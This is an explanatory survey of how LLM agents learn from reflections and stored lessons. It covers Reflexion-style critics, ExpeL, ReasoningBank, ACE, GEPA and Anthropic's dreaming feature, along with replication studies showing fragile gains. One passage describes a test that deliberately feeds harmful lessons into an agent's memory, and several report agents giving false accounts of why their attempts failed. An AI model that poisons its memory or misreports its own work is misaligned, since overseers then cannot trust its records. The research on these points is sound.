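A reflection can sound convincing and still miss the cause. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld, and labelled the main failures in each. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether anything went wrong in each attempt, at which steps, and why. Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but they answered all three correctly in fewer than 30% of attempts. When they fell short, the most common reason was a wrong diagnosis.

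The researchers then checked whether a good diagnosis went with better behaviour. An agent received the record of a past failure, sometimes followed by unrelated records, and then continued a task from just before where the same type of failure could happen. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure 48.5% of the time if the model had answered all three questions correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise.

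The published figures also imply a result that the paper doesn't state. When the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause, the agent avoided the failure only about 21% of the time, compared with 39.6% when the model hadn't found the right steps. This fits the false note about the index, where a specific but mistaken correction did more damage than a vague one. But these are correlations, and some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. The three questions also tested the model separately from the notes its agent wrote.

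Many reflections don't explain why an attempt failed. In the WebShop runs that Dixit and colleagues examined, 121 of 218 reflections from stuck tasks described the mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly comment on their progress and seldom identify why an approach failed. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing their formatting.

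Better information can make reflections more accurate without making the agent much more successful. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that picked out failed and repeated actions from the agent's ALFWorld record and added them, along with the task, to the reflection prompt. In the 16 games where the agent's reflections had never named the right object, 86% of the new reflections named it. The agent solved three of those games, compared with two when it had no memory.

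### Training the critic

Instead of relying on whatever critiques a model happens to write, developers can train it to write better ones. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, kept the weights of the actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, fixed and trained a separate critic with 7 billion weights. If G_i is the score of attempt i, the critic's reward for the note it writes afterwards is

r = G_{i+1} − G_i

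The critic wrote pairs of notes about the same failure, and the actor tried again with each. A note earned a positive reward if the next attempt scored higher. A second model learned from these results to predict which notes would help, and training then adjusted the critic's weights to make such notes more probable. The actor ran at temperature zero to reduce the effect of luck on the scores.

This training measures whether a note helped, which Reflexion does not do. It also doesn't require anyone to label the decisive step.

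The gains were uneven. With GPT-3 as the actor and four retries, the trained critic raised the success rate on ALFWorld from Reflexion's 84% (113 of 134 games) to 100%. On HotPotQA it raised the score from 50 to 54 of 100 questions, and on WebShop from 35 to 36 of 100 requests. The paper's introduction reports larger gains, of 18% on HotPotQA and 36% on ALFWorld, but these are not improvements over Reflexion.

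A note can earn a reward even if part of it is false. One HotPotQA question asked for the *Teen Titans* spin-off series in which a certain actress had voiced characters. The agent answered with both *Teen Titans* and *Teen Titans Go!*, when only the second was correct. An untrained critic recommended roughly the same searches the agent had already made. The trained critic's note usefully mentioned the spin-off, but it also claimed that the agent had found a video game instead of the series, even though the agent had included the series in its answer. The researchers present this as better analysis of the root cause, but it looks more like a helpful reminder attached to a false diagnosis.

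*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both actor and critic. When the model succeeds on a second attempt after reflecting, the training algorithm rewards only the tokens of the reflection. One task was to choose and fill in the right software function for a request. The other, Countdown, was to combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target. The table shows average accuracy for the four models trained on the first task and the six trained on the second.

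| Task and attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls, first attempt | 52.9% | 60.6% |
| Function calls, after reflecting | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| Countdown, first attempt | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Countdown, after reflecting | 19.4% | 35.5% |

Most of the improvement appeared on the first attempt, before the models had written any reflection. The benefit of reflecting and retrying grew by only about one point on function calls and four on Countdown. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning in general, which is possible because the actor and critic share weights. They didn't test a second attempt without a reflection, so even the gain between the first and second attempts may come partly from having another try.

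Later methods reward other signs of a useful critique. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the critic rewrites the actor's instructions, the actor repeats the previous batch of tasks with them, and the actor's new score becomes the critic's reward. *R³L* (2026) also trains a model to reflect and retry. Averaged over training, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its first attempt in 74% of retries on ALFWorld but only 37% on WebShop.

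All of these methods update a model's weights. Retroformer comes closest to avoiding this, because its actor never changes, and developers can use it with a model that they can reach only through a paid service. But its critic learned from thousands of scored notes on HotPotQA and hundreds on ALFWorld, and it would keep that skill even if every note were deleted. The method of Bensal and colleagues changes the actor too. After training, the share of Countdown problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved on its first attempt, with no notes in its context, rose from 6.0% to 34.9%.

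## Carrying lessons to new tasks

A Reflexion agent discards its notes when it finishes a task. Losing a note about where a lamp is does no harm. But over hundreds of tasks some problems recur, such as a website that hides old orders, and without a lasting record the agent has to solve them again each time.

Carrying lessons to new tasks takes more than saving the notes in a file. The system has to choose which experiences to record and remove details that apply to only one case. After a few dozen tasks, several entries will give the same advice and need merging. The agent also needs a way to find the right entry, whereas a Reflexion agent could reread its last few notes on the current task. Finally, the system has to delete wrong entries, because they no longer disappear when the task ends.

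The systems below handle these jobs in different ways, but all store text and leave the weights unchanged. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in several such systems, the stored text is only an input to a model that still decides each step. The agent may therefore not follow a good lesson even when it is in the store.

### ExpeL: rules that gain and lose votes

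*ExpeL*, whose agent practises on training tasks in the manner of Reflexion, turns the saved trajectories into a list of rules. GPT-4 reads the trajectories in small batches. Some batches pair a failure with a success on the same task, which helps to show what made the difference. Others contain successes on different tasks, which may share good habits. After each batch, GPT-4 can change the list with four operations:

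- ADD writes a new rule and gives it an importance count of 2.
- UPVOTE raises a rule's count by 1.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE lowers a rule's count by 1, and the program deletes the rule if the count reaches 0.

A new rule is therefore dropped after two objections unless a later batch supports it. This offers some protection against a bad rule drawn from a single odd run. However, the count measures only how often GPT-4 agrees with the rule, and nothing measures whether agents that follow it succeed more often.

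In the test phase, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its context contains all the rules and the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the actor, the success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotPotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Reflexion agents that could retry each task three times reached 40% on HotPotQA and 54% on ALFWorld. One rule was to consider an object's nature and typical use when searching for it. With that rule, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners, whereas it had previously tried drawers, countertops and cabinets.

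Rules helped the agent more than examples did on HotPotQA questions, where it scored 36% with rules alone and 31% with examples alone. Examples helped more on ALFWorld's household tasks, where it scored 55% with examples alone and 50% with rules alone. The examples also had to match the task. When the program picked successful trajectories at random, the agent completed only 42.5% of its ALFWorld games.

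Much of the HotPotQA gain probably came from GPT-4's greater ability. When GPT-3.5 wrote the rules, the agent scored 32%, only one point more than with examples alone. It also scored 32% with rules written by the researchers.

GPT-4 wrote worse rules when it read the agent's reflections as well as its trajectories, and the HotPotQA score fell from 39% to 29%. The paper attributes the drop to false statements in the reflections, which misled GPT-4. This is consistent with the wrong diagnoses in earlier experiments, and it suggests that comparing a failed trajectory with a successful one is safer than trusting the agent's account of the failure.

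The rules also helped on a somewhat different task. GPT-4 adapted the HotPotQA rules for FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and the success rate rose from 63% to 70%. Without examples of FEVER tasks to guide the adaptation, it rose only to 65%. The two tasks are fairly similar, since both use the same search tool.

### Agent Workflow Memory: procedures from successes

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that stores procedures, called workflows, for using websites. Each workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step records what the page shows, why the agent acts and which action it takes.

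The agent can learn while it works through a stream of tasks. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the model looks for parts of the trajectory that might be useful in other tasks. From an order for dry cat food, it might extract a workflow for finding a product, with "dry cat food" replaced by the placeholder {product-name}. The program adds the workflow to the memory for that website, and the agent reads it in later tasks. The agent learns nothing from attempts that the judge marks as failures.

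Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first saved a workflow for finding a place by its name. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed the saved steps, added new ones, and saved the longer workflow too.

The main test used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. With workflows, a GPT-4 agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent without human guidance completed 23.5%, but it received more information about each page. Given only the page information the workflow agent had, it completed 15.0%. Another system, which relied on 14 workflows people had written for these websites, completed 33.0%.

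WebArena's designers generated many tasks from shared templates, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve the next. Wang and colleagues ran a second test with only one task from each template. The workflow agent completed 33.2% of the tasks and the comparison agent 20.5%. The workflow agent's lead shrank from 20.5 points in the first test to 12.7, which suggests repeated templates explain part of the gain but not most of it.

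### Dynamic Cheatsheet: one document, rewritten each time

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, give the model a single document that it rewrites after every question. For question x_i and memory M_i, the method has two steps:

ỹ_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, ỹ_i)

The generator writes an answer. The curator is the same model with a different prompt. It has no answer key, so it judges the answer itself. It then decides what to save, corrects or removes old entries, and writes out the new memory. A variant retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, along with the model's answers to them, and updates the memory before answering.

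The table shows selected results. The cheatsheet prompt includes advice on solving problems and running code, so the researchers also tested it with an empty memory.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Cheatsheet prompt, empty memory | Best version with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Equation puzzles, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
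| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination, saved it in memory and reused it for nearly every later puzzle, which raised its score from 10% to 99%. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and hardly improved. GPT-4o's gain therefore depended on one program that happened to solve the entire benchmark, and is little evidence of how much memory would help on tasks without such a shortcut.

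Half of Claude's gain on AIME came from the prompt alone, and the other half amounts to four of the 30 questions. Still, Claude did much better with a memory of selected lessons than with the full record of earlier questions and answers, where it scored only 26.7%.

A weak model may fill its memory with bad advice. GPT-4o-mini's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% with the plain prompt to 13.3% with the retrieval version. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model producing too few correct solutions worth saving.

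### ReasoningBank: strategies from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also saves lessons from failure. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, then writes up to three items. It uses one prompt for successes, to consider why the approach worked, and another for failures, to consider what went wrong and how to prevent it. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Under both prompts, the model must leave out website names and other details of the task.

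To find lessons for a new task q, the program compares it with every earlier task q_i using cosine similarity:

sim(q, q_i) = e(q) · e(q_i) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(q_i)‖)

Here e(q) is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program adds the items from the most similar task to the agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent has to state whether it will use them.

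The researchers tested three models on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map website.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software projects, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

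Workflows helped far less here than they did with GPT-4 in the original paper. One possible reason is that newer models can already do routine website tasks without them. Another is that Ouyang and colleagues gave the workflow agent their own retrieval method, which probably retrieved fewer workflows.

With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks when it learned from successes alone and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. But adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense, since a warning about a failed procedure may help an agent, but copying the procedure is likely to hurt it.

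The judge correctly judged whether a run succeeded only 72.7% of the time. This seems not to have mattered much, because simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% led to similar results. Perhaps general advice such as "check the filters before you search" is sound whether or not the run it came from succeeded. Similarly, Melcer and colleagues found that false answers barely harmed the prompts their model wrote.

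On the shopping tasks, the agent did best with lessons from only one earlier task. It completed 39.0% of the tasks with no memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four. The drop from one to two is about seven of 187 tasks, which could be luck, but the score fell again with four.

ReasoningBank never merges or deletes items. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a model to tidy an agent's memory between tasks, describes ReasoningBank's store as fast-growing and heavy in its token use. In the original results, though, ReasoningBank used only 4% more tokens per task than the agent with no memory, while Agent Workflow Memory used 17% more. The more serious problem is probably that a false item stays in the store permanently and can be retrieved for any similar task.

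### ACE: small edits to prevent lost detail

A model that rewrites its whole memory can remove duplicates and errors, but it can also lose useful details. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that their curator sometimes wrote only that the previous content was preserved, so the next version of the memory contained that remark instead of the lessons.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a more dramatic case, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and music. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

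One case doesn't show how often a sudden collapse happens, but gradual loss is easy to explain. If each rewrite preserves a detail with probability p, the detail survives n rewrites with probability p^n. Even when p is 99%, only about 55% of details survive 60 rewrites. The agent can recover a lost detail only by learning it again.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a brevity bias, in which repeated rewriting tends to end in short, generic advice. They cite work on prompts for writing software tests, where rewriting kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

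Their own method, ACE, stores a "playbook" of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short text, and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. An update has four steps:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which bullets helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and draws lessons from it, refining them for up to five rounds.
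3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new bullets, without rewriting the old ones.
4. An ordinary program adds the new bullets, updates the counters and uses embeddings to find and merge near-duplicates.

Bullets that no update addresses therefore keep their exact wording. One model plays all three roles, so unlike in ExpeL, the advice doesn't come from a stronger model.

The table shows results for playbooks that the agent built on training tasks and then used, unchanged, on new ones. The AppWorld figures average the benchmark's completion scores. The finance figures average the scores on two tasks, labelling numbers in company filings and calculating with financial formulas.

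| Benchmark and model | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| AppWorld (normal tasks only), GPT-5.1 | 54.2% | 60.2% | 61.3% |
| Finance, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Finance, GPT-5.1 | 73.3% | 82.8% | 77.4% |

Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code runs. It mattered more in finance, where DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy at labelling numbers fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn from the test questions as it went, with no answers to check against. A lesson store needs external feedback for the same reason that a Reflexion agent does.

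The best evidence for small edits is a test on AppWorld's normal tasks. The agent scored 53.3% with no playbook, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the whole playbook each time, and 70.3% with small edits. Most of the gain on these tasks therefore came from editing the playbook rather than rewriting it, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Small edits also limited the damage from bad advice. The researchers told the reflector to give deliberately harmful lessons at regular intervals while it built a playbook for labelling numbers. When one update in five was harmful, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% when there were no harmful updates. Accuracy fell below the no-playbook score of 70.7% only when every update was harmful.

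### How much should an agent read?

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed notes because they can pick out the relevant parts themselves. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that irrelevant text competes for a model's limited attention, so a store should hold as much useful information as possible in few words.

ReasoningBank's results support the second view, since its agent did worse as it read more lessons. The ACE experiments don't clearly support the first. When labelling numbers, ACE was 78.6% accurate with a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3% accurate with a limit of 100,000. On that task, it needed a way to keep the right details and gained nothing from a very long playbook.

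How much guidance an agent needs probably also depends on the task. An agent that operates nine apps may need dozens of facts about their commands, while one rule is enough for the Game of 24. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that brief instructions often work better for HotPotQA. A long playbook also gives the agent more to read. On AppWorld, the agent with the playbook read more than twice as much text per task. In a test with GPT-5.1, however, 92% of the input came from a cache of text that the model had already processed, which made it much cheaper.

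### One lesson from start to finish

The three shopping website tasks below show how these parts fit together. The first two are invented, but the third comes from the ReasoningBank experiments.

A customer asks how much she spent in March. The agent opens her account page, adds up the purchases under "Recent Orders" and gives too low a total, because the list shows only the latest few. After learning the answer was wrong, the model writes a lesson: "The recent orders list is incomplete. For totals or older purchases, open the full order history." The lesson leaves out March and the amounts because they wouldn't help with other customers' questions.

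Later, another customer asks how many jackets he has bought. The agent makes the same mistake, and the model writes, "Check every page of the order history before counting purchases." The agent's memory now holds two nearly identical lessons. In ACE, a program would compare the embeddings of the two lessons and merge them if they were close enough. In ExpeL, GPT-4 could edit the first rule to mention checking every page, which would raise that rule's count from 2 to 3. ReasoningBank would keep both lessons.

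Then a customer asks for the date of their first purchase on the site. Like the earlier tasks, the question is about past orders, so its embedding is close to theirs and the program retrieves the lesson, even though the question doesn't involve spending or jackets. In the real experiment, the agent without memory looked only at "Recent Orders" and gave the date of the latest purchase. The agent with memory opened the full history and found the right date.

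Deleting lessons is harder. If someone asks what they ordered last, the short list is enough, and an agent that applies the lesson anyway will waste several steps. ACE's agent might then mark the lesson as harmful, but the lesson is true, and deleting it would bring back the original mistake. A counter doesn't show whether a lesson is false or was just used at the wrong time, so a good store also needs to record when each lesson applies.

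### GEPA: testing a reflection before keeping it

Reflections can also improve an agent's general instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a short prompt and let a model revise it in the light of what went wrong. Unlike Reflexion, GEPA tests each revision before keeping it. The method needs a set of training tasks with a way to score them, which it divides into feedback tasks and selection tasks. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

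1. Choose one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run the agent with it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and collect the trajectories, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
3. Have a model read this material, work out what the prompt got wrong or left out, and write a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. If its average score is no better, discard it.
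5. If it is better, score it on all the selection tasks and add it to the collection.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection tasks. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA revises them one at a time. It can also combine parts of two successful candidates.

Always revising the prompt with the best average could lead to a dead end, so GEPA chooses more broadly. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four selection tasks:

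| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

GEPA finds the best score on each task and lists the prompts that achieved it. It then drops any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier, the source of "Pareto" in the method's full name, Genetic-Pareto. A has the best score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B does worse on average, but it contains something that solves task 4.

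In one step of a question-answering system, the model had to write a second search query after the system had searched once and summarised the result. The starting prompt for this step only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's final prompt is about a page long. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things a question is about, and tells the model to look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

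Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better on a single task. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, or scored attempts, while GEPA used as few as roughly 700, one thirty-fifth as many.

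The result fits Shinn and colleagues' argument for learning from sentences rather than rewards, since GEPA's model can use the text of an error message, while GRPO gets only a number. But the comparison covers one small model and one training set-up, and more training might have helped GRPO. The rollout counts leave out the model calls that write the reflections, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in rollouts.

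GEPA's tests also take many attempts. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, it used about 70% of its attempts to check candidate prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.4% there with their own method, ACE, and 46.4% with GEPA. On a set of database questions, ACE scored 52.9% and GEPA 52.2%, but GEPA did better on the harder ones. A single prompt seems to work well for tasks that need a general approach, and a playbook for tasks that need many separate facts.

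### Dreaming: reorganising memory between sessions

Companies now include lesson stores in their products. In May 2026, Anthropic added a feature called dreaming to Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who want to run agents on its platform. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that looks for patterns across an agent's past sessions, including recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have arrived at, and a team's shared preferences. The company released it as a research preview, and developers had to request access.

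The agents already had a memory, which Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes as files that several agents can share, with a log of which agent and session each one came from. Agents add to these files as they work, but each agent sees only its own session, so over time the store fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries.

Anthropic's *Dreams*, the feature's documentation, explains how a dream deals with this:

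1. The developer selects one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and can add instructions such as "focus on coding-style preferences".
2. Claude reads the store and the full transcripts of the sessions.
3. It writes a new store, in which it merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds insights from the sessions.
4. The developer reviews the new store and attaches it to future sessions, or discards it. Developers who prefer not to review can let dreaming update the memory automatically.

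A dream usually takes from a few minutes to a few tens of minutes, and it costs more when the sessions are longer or there are more of them. The instructions can set priorities but can't reliably change a particular sentence, so developers have to make such edits by hand.

Dreaming differs from the research systems mainly in its timing. Reflexion and ACE draw lessons from one new trajectory at a time. A dream can compare up to 100 sessions, so it is more likely to distinguish a recurring problem from a one-off.

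Because a dream writes out a complete new store, it could lose details in the way ACE's designers warned about. As a safeguard, Anthropic leaves the original store unchanged so that a developer can go back to it, but even with automatic updates, someone has to notice the loss first.

Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value makes sense for facts that change, such as a customer's address. It is riskier for lessons, because the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion in the latest session.

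Anthropic says that dreaming "verifies and enriches" memory, but its documentation doesn't describe a test like GEPA's, in which the agent attempts tasks with the old and new versions and the system keeps the better one. Developers who don't run such a test themselves have to judge the new memory store by reading it.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in the company's own tests after they began to remember things like workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the original completion rate. A sixfold rise is possible only if the agents had been completing fewer than 17% of their tasks, so they may have been failing repeatedly because of a few problems that a short note could solve.

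## Whether agents use their lessons and whether the gains last

Researchers have usually measured how much saved lessons help a web agent by running it once through a list of tasks in a fixed order. A single run can't separate the effect of the lessons from luck, and a fixed order can't show how much the results depend on which tasks come first. Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the agent acted on the content of its lessons.

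### Repeated runs in different orders

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated the measurement for Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They used web tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require interpreting images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer relationship management software). GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and also wrote the notes. Before writing each note, it received the benchmark's result for the attempt, whereas the original systems relied on a model's judgement of success, so the notes should have been better than usual.

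The researchers ran each experiment three times and compared the results with a no-memory baseline, the same agent without its lesson store. On the two larger benchmarks, they also shuffled the tasks into two other orders. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark and memory system | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
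| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, Agent Workflow Memory | 29.7% | 28.0% | – | – |
| SCUBA, ReasoningBank | 29.7% | 31.1% | – | – |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. The significance test gave p = 0.23, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 23% of such comparisons. With three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. A small real gain is plausible, but six full runs weren't enough to establish it.

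In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below the baseline, or roughly 37 tasks. The default order tends to begin with easy tasks. In two of the task sets plotted, the plain agent's success rate started around 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its memory with methods that worked, while one that starts with hard tasks has to write its first lessons about failures it may not understand and then keeps rereading them.

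That explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because shuffling didn't hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena. The published tables also don't include a run of the plain agent in a shuffled order. Some WebArena tasks change the websites, for instance by posting to a forum. If those changes persisted from one task to the next, the order could affect any agent, and part of the loss would not come from the notes.

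ReasoningBank originally reported a gain of 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues tested the same model and found scores of 49.0% without memory, 51.0% with ReasoningBank in the default order and 48.0% after one shuffle. The original experiments left out the map website and used a different agent program. The newer program started from a higher score, so there was less for the notes to add.

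Scores also tended to vary more between runs when the agent had memory. Their standard deviation across three runs rose in 17 of 24 combinations of memory system and task domain. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the plain agent's best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points, and ReasoningBank's by 7.8. If memory had no effect on the spread, 17 or more increases would occur about 3% of the time, although this overstates the evidence because both systems share one baseline. The spread rose in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it's uncertain whether memory generally adds noise. Either way, scores vary enough that a single run can easily show a gain of several points that the next run won't repeat.

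A third memory system did no better. It let an agent keep notes in a set of files and edit them in several steps. On a benchmark of office tasks such as scheduling and email, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with this memory, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 30.5% to 29.7%.

### How one bad note spreads

The researchers read some of the notes to find out why they helped so little. In one WebArena task, the agent had to determine whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website's directions page didn't work properly, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's address and calculated the distance between them with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It multiplied the result, 21.7 km, by 1.3 to approximate the road distance, estimated a drive of 20 to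 40 minutes, and answered yes.

The answer was right, and the agent saved a note recommending coordinates as a "robust routing fallback". In later tasks about travel times, it retrieved this note and used the formula again, which sometimes produced another correct answer and another note. The earlier the formula entered the store, the more often the agent later retrieved it. Chance determined how early this happened, so runs with identical setups diverged. ReasoningBank's best and worst runs on the map tasks differed by 8.3 points, compared with 2.8 without memory, and the average was 48.6%, down from 53.2% without memory. The formula may explain some of this, but the researchers didn't measure how much.

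The oracle label for the airport task made things worse because the benchmark accepted any answer containing "yes", so a rough estimate earned the same reward as a proper route. An oracle label can keep an agent from learning that a wrong answer was right, but the agent can still learn a poor method that happened to give the right answer.

In many other notes, the agent advised itself to do things it couldn't do. It often suggested using a website's API, an interface for programs, although it could only click and type in a browser. It also suggested asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so it could end up waiting until time ran out. Ye and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, because the model that wrote the notes lacked information about the limits of the environment and the exact requirements of each task.

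In another task, the user mentions jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asks to see something that could help. To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical information instead. After failing, it concluded that it should collect more details about a patient before giving medical advice, which is sensible for a doctor but doesn't help an agent find a product in a shop.

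A fault in the benchmark produced a similar result. The agent was asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day and correctly answered $0.00, but the checking program required "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then wrote a note about looking for purchases in other accounts.

The researchers tried to repair ReasoningBank by giving the note-writer the scoring criteria for the finished task, error messages from failed clicks and typing, and instructions to leave out APIs and requests for confirmation. With all three, the score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. The researchers report that this recovered 31% of the loss, but the paper's scores give slightly different figures. The agent regained 4.0 of the 9.1 points it had lost across the two orders relative to the no-memory baseline, or 44%, and about a third of the loss relative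 to ReasoningBank's own score in the default order.

By either measure, the agent with repaired notes still did worse than the agent with no notes. The scoring criteria can even contain parts of the correct answer, which few real users could supply. Missing information therefore explains some of the damage, but the rest is unexplained.

### Does the content of a lesson matter?

The haversine note did harm because the agent followed it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found that agents often don't follow their lessons at all. They write an agent's output as

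y = π_θ([x; M_raw(x); M_cond(x)])

where x is the task, M_raw(x) is the set of past trajectories that the agent retrieves for it, and M_cond(x) is the set of condensed lessons. The researchers kept x and the weights θ fixed, damaged one of the two kinds of memory, and checked whether the agent's success rate changed. If it didn't, the agent probably wasn't relying on what they had damaged.

They damaged trajectories by deleting the content and leaving the heading, putting the steps in random order, or substituting trajectories from unrelated tasks. They emptied or replaced condensed lessons in the same way. They also corrupted important parts of some lessons, such as the names of actions, and replaced others with strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

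The tests covered ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system for groups of agents. Removing the trajectories from ExpeL or Dynamic Cheatsheet sharply lowered the success rate on most tasks, and using empty or irrelevant trajectories did similar damage. Removing or scrambling the condensed lessons usually left the success rate about the same. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were no more sensitive to losing their lessons in ExpeL, even though the model writes its own lessons there and a larger one should have had better ones.

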